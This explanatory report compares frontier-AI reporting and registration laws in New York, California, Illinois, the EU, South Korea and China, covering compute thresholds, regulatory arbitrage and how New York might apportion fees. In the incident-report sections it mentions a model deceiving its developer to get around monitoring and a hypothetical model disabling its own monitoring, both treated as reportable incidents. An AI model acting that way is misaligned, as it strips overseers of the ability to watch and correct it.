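# Where AI developers report and register: competition between jurisdictions and how regulators can limit it

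## AI reporting and registration, and what it means to choose a jurisdiction

AI reporting and registration rules require the developers of the largest AI models to tell a public authority who they are, what risks they have found in their models and what has gone wrong. A filing duty is a legal duty to send such information to an authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted filing duties since 2024, and the United States had a federal version from October 2023 to January 2025. The duties overlap but differ in cost, secrecy and speed. Because developers have some choice over where they do business, they may prefer one authority to another, and governments may compete to attract them.

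The laws cover a small group of companies, identified partly by how much computation they use to train their models. A compute threshold is the number of training operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) above which a law covers a model. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is 10^26 operations, which 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach in about twelve days of continuous use. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. These definitions are materially identical in the three states, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of the statutes, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

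Early advocates of using compute knew it was a crude measure. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, suggested it as an initial way to find models that might be dangerous before anyone knows whether they are. The paper added that the scope of regulation should later take account of other features, since good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

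### What a developer files

The simplest filing is a registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must submit a "disclosure statement" with its business names, its principal address, its New York offices and three contacts. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the developer. The state publishes the names of registered companies, and each pays an assessment to cover its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar registration and charge, while California, according to Latham & Watkins' comparison, has no registration.

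An authority that is notified of a large training run learns of the model early, sometimes before the model exists. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the American figure, so it covers more models. The New York and Illinois statutes do not require such a notice. A company becomes a frontier developer in New York as soon as it starts a large enough run, but the items the statute lists for registration describe the company, not its models.

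The periodic risk summary covers a developer's in-house use of its own models, which outsiders can hardly observe. A company may use a model to write code or carry out research for months before releasing it, or may never release it. In New York, a large frontier developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use, normally every three months, to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois the summary goes to the emergency management agency, and in California to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest on the news site CalMatters.

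The last requirement is the incident report, which every frontier developer must file, whatever its revenue. The New York State Senate's text defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A theft of weights that hurts nobody therefore falls outside the definition. The report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether internal use was involved.

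Developers must also publish documents on their own websites, mainly a safety framework and a report for each new model. These documents matter less to the choice of jurisdiction than what a company sends privately to one authority, because officials in Texas or Brussels can also read a document published for California.

The New York legislature gave its reasons for these requirements in the act. It found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information, and that the state needs prompt word of incidents to keep track of new risks. Anderljung and colleagues argued more generally that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in a model and that models can spread quickly, so regulators need information about development before they can know whom to regulate or how. Reporting and registration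 do not make a model safer by themselves. A quarterly summary is useful only if an official reads it, understands it and has the power to act on it.

### How the duties came about

The US federal government acted first, through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about its training activities, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of adversarial safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

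In September 2024 a bureau of the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order applied nationally, so moving from one state to another did not change a developer's duty to report. All three state laws later used the order's main threshold, 10^26 operations.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They include giving notice of large training runs and reporting serious incidents, mainly to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

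California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. By then the federal government had gone from having no reporting rule to opposing the states' rules. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later and signed an amended, final version on 27 March 2026.

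Illinois followed in July 2026. According to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, Governor JB Pritzker said before signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation. The federal government had by then set up a review of new frontier models, but it was voluntary. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae (2026), a Spanish-language news outlet, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Illinois's registration duty starts on the same day, and its audit requirement, the first in the country, starts in 2028.

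### What a developer can choose

A connecting factor is a fact that brings a developer under a law, such as where it trains its models or where it sells. The example developer, an invented company, has a Delaware charter, a California headquarters, a training site in Texas, customers in New York and the EU, and $20 billion in revenue. It can change four things about this arrangement, some far more easily than others.

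A developer can incorporate elsewhere with little more than paperwork, but doing so has almost no effect under New York's act, because the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, regardless of where the developer is incorporated. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies that the location of their head office alone does not determine coverage.

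A developer can train its models somewhere else, but moving is slow and expensive because training needs electricity, chips and buildings. A company that trained in New York and did nothing else there could escape the act by leaving. The example developer already trains in Texas, but this doesn't exempt it, because it sells to New Yorkers.

Under these laws, the choice that matters for the example developer is whether to sell in a state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which the law firm takes to mean effectively every major frontier developer in the world. To avoid the laws, the developer would have to give up its customers in those states.

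A developer can also sometimes influence who handles its file. The EU requires a company from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative inside it, and the company may pick the representative and the member state. The choice of member state mostly determines the company's postal address in the EU, because the AI Office supervises the model wherever the representative is based. In New York, a developer can propose its own timetable for risk summaries, which applies if the regulator agrees.

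Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully arranging where a firm is based, trains or sells so that a lighter set of rules applies. If the example developer withdrew its models from New York to avoid the act, that would be arbitrage. If it kept its New York customers and skipped registration on the theory that its servers are in Texas, that would be non-compliance. Regulators need to distinguish the two because they call for different remedies. Inspections and fines can address non-compliance, but to reach a company that has actually left, a legislature has to change the connecting factor or agree on common rules with its neighbours.

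Some manoeuvres fit neither description. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations lawfully stays below the threshold in all three states without moving anything, though it would still have to notify the EU. Putting the revenue in a sister company does not avoid the $500 million test, which includes affiliates' revenue.

### Two views of competition between governments

Jurisdictional competition means governments setting rules, fees or secrecy to attract or keep firms. The American judge Louis Brandeis gave the classic images for and against it in two Supreme Court dissents. In 1932 he described a state as a laboratory that can try out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. In 1933 he described a race "not of diligence but of laxity," in which American states had loosened their company law to sell charters.

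On the pessimistic view, a state that wants the jobs and tax revenue an AI developer brings will offer lower filing fees, longer deadlines or stricter secrecy. Its neighbour will match the offer, and both will end up with weaker rules than either would have chosen alone. On the optimistic view, nobody yet knows which filings are useful, and governments will find out by comparing different rules. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. After a few years, officials should be able to see whether the faster reports were useful, and states will come under pressure to drop forms that nobody reads.

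What has happened so far is consistent with either explanation. The earlier version of New York's act, as Mondaq summarised it, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing and required them to commission an annual independent audit. The final version adopted California's thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and has no audit requirement. That looks like a move towards the more lenient state's rules, but a wish for uniform rules would explain it just as well. About three months later, Illinois adopted its own audit requirement, which is hard to reconcile with a race to the bottom.

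The disagreement depends largely on who is harmed when a rule is too weak. If a state's residents bear both the burden of a filing duty and the harm from its absence, their government has good reason to get the balance right, and competition may help it do so. Catastrophic risk is different because the harm can occur outside the state that hosts the developer. The state laws define this risk using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A government that weakens its reporting rules can keep the jobs while people elsewhere bear most of the risk. So the laboratory argument is probably right about the format of a registration form or how often to renew it, but it is much weaker for incident reports and risk summaries.

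Suppressing the competition also has a drawback for governments. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments already use AI rules, along with privacy and intellectual property law, to promote national interests, and that this forces a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Lancieri argues that clubs of like-minded countries may harmonise their rules in response, but that differing interests and high stakes will divide them again.

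### Whether a developer can pick one authority

None of the regimes described here lets a developer choose a single authority for all purposes. The EU comes close to having a single authority for these models, but EU law determines which authority that is. In the United States, duties under different laws accumulate. New York's act adds its obligations to those under any other law, and so does the engrossed version (the text before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither has a clause accepting a filing made in another state.

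Both laws allow a federal rule to replace some or all of the state's requirements. New York's regulator may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer may then follow that rule, but must send New York a copy of each report at the same time. Registration and the quarterly summaries stay with the state. Illinois goes further by providing that compliance with a designated federal rule can count as compliance with the entire act, if the federal rule also requires independent audits. This is the closest American law comes to a single authority for Illinois purposes, but for now no federal rule qualifies. Latham & Watkins treats a qualifying federal framework as something the administration might still adopt.

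This limits what direct evidence on arbitrage can show. To get a friendlier regulator, a developer has to move a training site or leave a market. Decisions that large have many causes, and a filing duty is likely to be a minor one. The record is also very short, since California's duties are less than a year old and those of New York and Illinois have yet to begin. Older systems, such as company charters, offer decades of evidence, but under those systems a firm could often change its legal home and keep its customers. The AI laws have largely removed that option by applying where the model is used.

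## Working out where a developer must file

To trace the example developer's duties under each law, suppose that it already sells a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it counts as a large frontier developer in all three states. In March 2027 it will begin training a successor in Texas, with a planned 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers in San Francisco will start using the successor in June, and customers will get it in September.

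### The three state laws

Whether New York's act covers the successor depends mainly on the word "deployed" in its scope clause. Under the New York State Senate's text, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model mainly for development or testing does not count. One paying customer in Manhattan is therefore enough to bring the successor under the act, wherever the company trained it.

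The developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. A private company's list of owners must go back five years, so an investor who sold a 6 percent stake in 2024 would still appear on it. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50 percent or more. The regulator can make rules that require more than the registration, quarterly summaries and 72-hour incident reports. For example, it could require developers to submit their safety frameworks.

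*California SB 53* (2025) imposes duties on any person who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, and no clause confines it to models in California. The lack of a geographic limit makes no difference to the example developer, whose head office and engineers are in the state. For a company with no presence in California, the limits would come from general law. Californian courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct wholly outside the state, and the US Constitution restricts how far one state can regulate business in another.

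In California the developer files only quarterly risk summaries and incident reports. It can replace the quarterly timetable with another reasonable one by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to a change. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, which could matter to a developer with government customers.

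The example developer's main markets are New York and the EU, but its online product is also available in Illinois unless the company blocks it there, which few American services do. Assuming the developer doesn't, it needs a disclosure statement in Illinois too, because the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without one. The developer must renew the statement every year. The other duties in the Illinois act, like those in California's, have no territorial clause.

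The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework and the annual audit requirement begin a year later. The clauses on incident reports and quarterly summaries have no later date, so on a plain reading they apply from 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the most significant difference from the other two states. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

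Because the duties accumulate, one incident can require several reports. Suppose that at noon on Monday 4 October 2027, after the launch, staff find good evidence that the successor has been disabling its own monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. By noon on Thursday, the developer must report to New York's office and send separate reports to Illinois's agency and attorney general. Its report to California is due by 19 October.

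In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for its own investigation to finish. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident, a date that is easier to dispute. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police.

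### The European Union

The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the European Union market, wherever they are established. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rough test of whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that passes this test but can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose. If a general-purpose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act presumes that it carries systemic risk, meaning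 risk that is specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the Union market. The developer must then notify the Commission.

The example developer already sells in the EU, so it will have given an authorised representative there a written mandate, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The successor model needs a separate notice. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the two weeks for giving that notice can start as soon as it becomes known that the model will cross the threshold.

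That earlier start will nearly always apply. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) that Mishcon de Reya also reproduces. If the example developer's board approves the computing budget on 1 February 2027, a careful lawyer would count the two weeks from that day and file by 15 February. The notice must include the estimated amount of compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

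When it files the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the threshold that meets other criteria. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on those criteria can request a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

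The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed and Meta has not, sets more exact deadlines. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the model-testing organisation METR, lists them as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories must also send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

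The European and American lists of incidents overlap only partly, despite their similar names. If thieves copy the example developer's weights and nobody is harmed, the developer must report the theft to Brussels within five days if it is a signatory, but owes no report to any of the three states. All three states would require a report of the disabled monitoring in October, but a model deceiving its developer without causing harm does not clearly fit any of the European categories.

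### South Korea and China

The example developer does not sell in South Korea or China, but doing so would add filings. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. If a model was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets further tests of sophistication and risk, its developer must assess and reduce the risks and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A foreign company without a Korean office must also appoint a domestic representative if it exceeds any of several size thresholds. One threshold is worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), so the example developer would need a representative soon after it started selling there.

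China's rules have no compute threshold. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The provider of a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Older rules on recommendation algorithms allow ten working days after launch for this filing, but in practice providers of public chatbots complete it before launch. The measures exempt companies that build and use generative AI without offering it to the public in the mainland, so a Beijing laboratory that kept its model in-house would have no filing duty under them.

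| Law | What brings the developer in | Compute threshold | What it files with an authority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | More than 10^26 | Disclosure statement*; internal-use risk summary*; incident report | 1 January 2027, then every two years; every three months; 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Training a covered model; no territorial clause | More than 10^26 | Internal-use risk summary*; incident report | Every three months; 15 days |
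| Illinois SB 315 | For registration, a model at least partly in the state; no territorial clause for the other duties | More than 10^26 | Disclosure statement*; internal-use risk summary*; incident report; redacted audit report* | 1 January 2027, then every year; every three months; 72 hours; 30 days after receipt, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the Union market | More than 10^25 | Notice of the model; incident report | Two weeks; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
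| South Korea AI Basic Act | An effect on the Korean market or Korean users | At least 10^26, with further tests | Results of risk assessment and mitigation; name of domestic representative | The ministry sets the details |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in the mainland | None | Security assessment and algorithm filing | In practice, before launch |

*Only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates.

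### What each move would change

Reincorporating the example developer in Nevada would change none of the duties in the table. Reincorporating in Ireland would remove one, the duty to appoint an authorised representative, because the company would no longer be a provider from outside the Union. Its notices and incident reports would stay the same.

Moving the head office from San Francisco to Austin would add to a developer's paperwork. The disclosure statement includes the principal address, so the developer would have to file new statements in New York and Illinois. California's duties would still formally apply, since they do not depend on having an office there. However, the developer would have a better argument in court that California has no authority to ask about models that the company's staff use only in Texas. It would also no longer be subject to some of California's whistleblower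 protections, which, according to Kodama and Chen, cover employees based in the state.

Moving the training site would remove no filing duty, since the example developer already trains in a state with no comparable law.

The remaining option is to withdraw from a market, which has a different effect under each law. In the EU, a developer need not give notice of a model it never supplies there, but models already on sale stay covered. To escape New York's law, the developer would have to end its sales and make sure that none of its models is developed or operating in the state, which might mean closing an engineering office. Leaving Illinois would end the duty to register and pay, but the act has no clause that ends the duty to file incident reports or summaries. California's law has no such clause either. A developer that had left either state would have to persuade a court that the state's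 power over it ended when it left.

New York's explicit scope clause therefore makes its act the easiest of the three for a developer to get out of. A law without such a clause has nominally wider coverage, but it is uncertain how much of that coverage a court would uphold. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states, but that law covered meat sold in California. A state would find it harder to defend requiring reports about a model that nobody in the state can buy.

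Suppose the example developer partly withdraws from New York by refusing customers there, but a Texan software company builds an accounting program on its model and sells the program to firms in Albany. The act does not define "operating", so it is unclear whether the model is operating in New York. This matters little if the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, because it has then made the model available to New Yorkers too.

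### Models used only inside the company

From June to September 2027, the successor will exist only on servers in Texas, and only engineers in San Francisco will work with it. Authorities most need the quarterly summaries during periods like this, but their coverage is incomplete.

California's duty is the most straightforward. A large frontier developer must summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of "its frontier models", which include the successor. Illinois uses much the same wording.

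New York imposes the same duty, but the scope clause limits the whole act to models with a presence in the state. On a literal reading, the successor has no presence there until September, so the developer would have to give New York a summary about its older model but not about the more capable successor. If ten engineers in its Manhattan office began using the successor, or helped to build it, the model would probably be operating or developed partly in New York, and the duty would apply. The company could avoid the duty by blocking that office's access to the model.

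This is regulatory arbitrage, and the developer gives up almost nothing because it keeps all its New York customers. It also gains little for now, because California and Illinois would receive the summary anyway. The gap would matter more if a court struck down one of those states' laws, or if a developer had all its research staff in Texas and challenged whether California's law applies to it. New York's regulator could narrow the gap by defining "operating" broadly in its rules, but it cannot remove a limit that the legislature wrote into the law.

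Whether a developer must notify the EU depends on what it intends. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the notice duty applies to a model that is still in training. These provisions are consistent if the duty falls on companies that plan to sell the model in the Union, which is the natural reading. A developer that hasn't decided whether to launch in Europe can argue for waiting, and an official would find that argument hard to disprove.

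A company that never sells its model has a stronger case. It could use a very capable system for years to write software or design drugs without placing it on the Union market. A recital (artificialintelligenceact.eu) provides that the relevant obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. If staff in the Union used the model, the Act's separate rules on AI systems might apply, because those rules cover putting a system into service in the Union for a company's own use. They do not include the two-week notice.

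### How developers count compute

Developers estimate how much compute they used to train a model. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives two methods, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers: the chips in use, the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice. The example developer plans to run 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of peak for 52 days, or about 4.5 million seconds:

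100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 4.5 × 10^6 = 1.8 × 10^26

The architecture method starts from the model. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). Two of the six operations process the token, and four work out how to adjust the parameter. With a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

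6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26

At this pace the run passes the European threshold on its third day and the American state threshold after about a month. Small errors in the estimate don't matter for a run this large, but they would for a company trying to stay just below a threshold. The same chips running for 26 days would perform 9 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent of peak, which is under the state threshold, but would exceed it at 45 percent.

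All three states count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification toward a model's total. A company that spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, although neither stage alone would qualify. The state definitions do not mention compute used to generate artificial training data with another model, but a recital of the EU AI Act expressly includes it.

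Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is a larger gap. It can transfer much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Under the Commission's guidelines, the large model's compute counts towards the small model's total when determining whether the small one is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The state laws have no such rule. If the example developer used 10^25 operations to distil its successor model into a smaller one, the smaller model would arguably not be a frontier model, and an incident involving it alone might not have to be reported. The company would still have to register and send summaries because of the large model.

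When one company modifies another's model, the wording of each law decides who must file. For example, a start-up might download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and add 10^24 of its own. New York and California count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, computing power above the threshold, which appears to exclude the start-up. The Illinois definition refers to a person who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the threshold, which leaves more doubt about whose computing counts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the start-up would become the provider in the EU only if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model with systemic risk, it would then have the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

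The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities but defends it as reasonably easy for companies to estimate. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update its AI law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. The present threshold does fairly well on the first point but badly on the second, because the chip logs and training records belong to the developer.

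### Revenue and the shape of the group

The $500 million test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, and anyone under common control with it. Minority investors can be hard to classify. If a cloud company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30 percent of a laboratory that earns $400 million, the laboratory is a large frontier developer only if the stake amounts to control. The statutes do not define control, so the answer could depend on board seats and veto rights that the public never sees.

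The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earns $100 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2029. One that raises billions from investors and sells nothing may never become one, however powerful its models are. The EU's notice requirement has no revenue test, so such a laboratory would have to notify the EU if it planned to sell in Europe, but not if it only used its models internally.

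The three laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their computing. If the example developer set up a Texas subsidiary to do the training and kept its customers in the parent company, the parent could argue that it is not a frontier developer because the subsidiary trained the model. New York and Illinois could answer that their laws define a person to include a group of persons "acting in concert", which describes a parent and its training subsidiary well. SB 53 has no such definition of its own, but the arrangement would achieve little there either, since the subsidiary would count as large through its parent's revenue and would have to file.

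### The case for covering companies instead of models

A law can cover a company that meets some test and then apply to everything the company does with advanced AI, or it can test each model separately. The state laws mix the two approaches. Registration and the revenue test concern the company, while the compute threshold and New York's scope clause concern individual models. Most of the gaps described above come from the model-level provisions. A developer can distil a model to get it below the threshold, or keep it out of one state while selling others there, but can't do either with the company as a whole.

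Company tests are also easier for an outsider to check. Audited accounts show revenue, and a law could require them to show spending on research or on computing, which was the test in New York's earlier bill. The risks also often depend on how the company operates, such as whether it lets a model work unsupervised on its own code and how well it guards the model's weights. These practices can change while the model stays the same.

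There are good reasons to keep filing tests based on the model. A revenue test alone would miss a laboratory that sells nothing, yet cover a supermarket group with huge revenue and a small chatbot, which should not have to file quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. California's legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a compute threshold does that reasonably well. Officials also need to know about particular models, since a notice that a company is doing advanced research would do little to help a regulator prepare for a specific launch.

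It is probably best to use compute or spending to decide which companies are covered, and then apply the standing duties to all their advanced models. New York would have to change its scope clause so that coverage depends on whether the developer does business in the state. The example developer could then no longer keep its successor model out of the quarterly summaries by blocking one office. It would have to give up all its New York customers to avoid reporting on any of its models. The wider clause would also invite a constitutional challenge, because New York would be demanding information about models that had never entered the state. The state would argue that the developer's New York customers depend on a company whose most dangerous work may take place before anything goes on sale.

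## Comparing the fees

New York's assessment pays for the office that reads developers' filings. Section 1428 of the act, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the Department of Financial Services to divide the cost of administering the act among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed its disclosure statement and paid its share.

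"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the section does not specify in proportion to what. The department could charge every developer the same amount, or base the shares on revenue, computing power or the number of models. National Law Review's guide, written after the registration portal opened in November 2026, mentions assessment payments but gives neither a basis nor an amount. It is unclear whether the department has decided on either, though its rulemaking power would let it do so. California's agency lacks such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

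The size of Illinois's fee is also unclear. In California, which has no registration, developers appear to file their reports for free. The EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models set no fee for notices or incident reports either, so taxpayers pay for reading them. The EU does charge for supervision under its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay an annual fee of up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income.

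### What New York's office will cost

New York's legislature gave DIGIT $10.4 million for the fiscal year that began in April 2026, about half of the $21.2 million Governor Hochul had requested, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026). The report does not indicate how much of this money developers will repay.

Developers may repay less than the full $10.4 million. The department can recover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, and its acting head, Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, described DIGIT as a central body for digital safety and technological governance, which is a much wider job than supervising frontier AI. However, Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, an article on a Ukrainian financial news site, describes the $10.4 million as money for implementing the act, to be spent on computer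 systems and staff. The office is also still small, and made its first full-time hire, a deputy director, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

Developers could also pay more than DIGIT's own budget, because the act covers "all direct and indirect costs", which could include part of the salaries of people elsewhere in the department. Some of the department's technology and cybersecurity specialists already work on the act, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA. Large developers also pay for the work created by incident reports from smaller frontier developers, which must report incidents but owe no assessment, and by the public's reports of suspected incidents.

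The department has licensed cryptocurrency companies since 2015, and how it bills them for supervision is a reasonable guide to how it might bill AI developers. Under the billing rule, as reproduced in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, each company receives five bills for a fiscal year. Four are quarterly, each for about a quarter of the expected annual amount, and the fifth corrects for what the department actually spent. A company that holds a licence for any part of a quarter pays for the whole quarter.

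The bills to cryptocurrency companies have a different legal basis. The statute, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, lets the department recover only expenses "solely attributable" to regulating those companies, divided in whatever proportions the superintendent considers "just and reasonable". The AI act allows the department to recover a wider range of costs but seems to give it less freedom in dividing them. When the department proposed the cryptocurrency bills, it planned to scale them to company size, according to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*. It could do the same for AI developers, since a share based on revenue is also pro rata.

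### Equal shares and shares by revenue

Suppose that administering the act costs $10 million a year and that five large frontier developers register. Both figures are invented, although the cost is close to DIGIT's first budget. If the developers split the cost equally, each pays $2 million. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for the example developer, which has $20 billion in revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, it is about 0.4 percent, or 40 times as much relative to revenue.

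If one company leaves New York, the other four pay $2.5 million each. If a second leaves, the remaining three pay about $3.3 million each. Each departure therefore gives the remaining companies a slightly stronger reason to leave, and this effect is greatest for the smallest company.

If companies split the total in proportion to revenue, what each one pays depends on who else has registered. Suppose the five companies have $100 billion in combined revenue, divided as in the table. Each then pays 0.01 percent of its revenue, and the example developer happens to pay the same $2 million as before.

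| Company's revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Equal shares after the largest company leaves | Shares by revenue after the largest company leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $2 million | $6 million | none | none |
| $20 billion (example developer) | $2 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| $15 billion | $2 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $3.75 million |
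| $4.5 billion | $2 million | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $1.125 million |
| $0.5 billion | $2 million | $50,000 | $2.5 million | $125,000 |

Setting shares by revenue keeps the smallest company's bill low, even after the largest company leaves. But the office comes to rely on the $60 billion company, which pays 60 percent of the total. If that company left, every other bill would become two and a half times as large. If the smallest company left instead, the example developer's bill would rise by only about $10,000.

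One argument for equal shares is that the office's routine work for a company does not grow much with the company's revenue, since every large developer submits the same disclosure statement and quarterly summaries. Equal shares are also easy to check, because anyone who knows the total cost can divide it by the number of registered developers on the public list.

If the department set each developer's share by revenue, it would have to decide which revenue to count. If it counted the worldwide revenue of the whole group, as the $500 million test does, a company that earns most of its money from advertising could pay for most of an AI office. If it counted only sales in New York, a developer could reduce its bill by selling less there, and the developer and the department could argue about where an online sale takes place.

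Another problem with equal shares is that the fee jumps at the revenue threshold. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million would owe nothing one year and $2 million the next. If shares were based on revenue, it would owe about $50,000, so it would have much less reason to hold its revenue down or to argue about which companies count as affiliates.

Charging for each report would be the worst option, because it would penalise the developers that report most readily. New York's assessment mostly avoids this. If an incident report led to $50,000 of extra work for the office and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $10,000, including the one that filed the report. Such a small sum is unlikely to deter a company from reporting, though the other four might fairly object to paying for someone else's incident.

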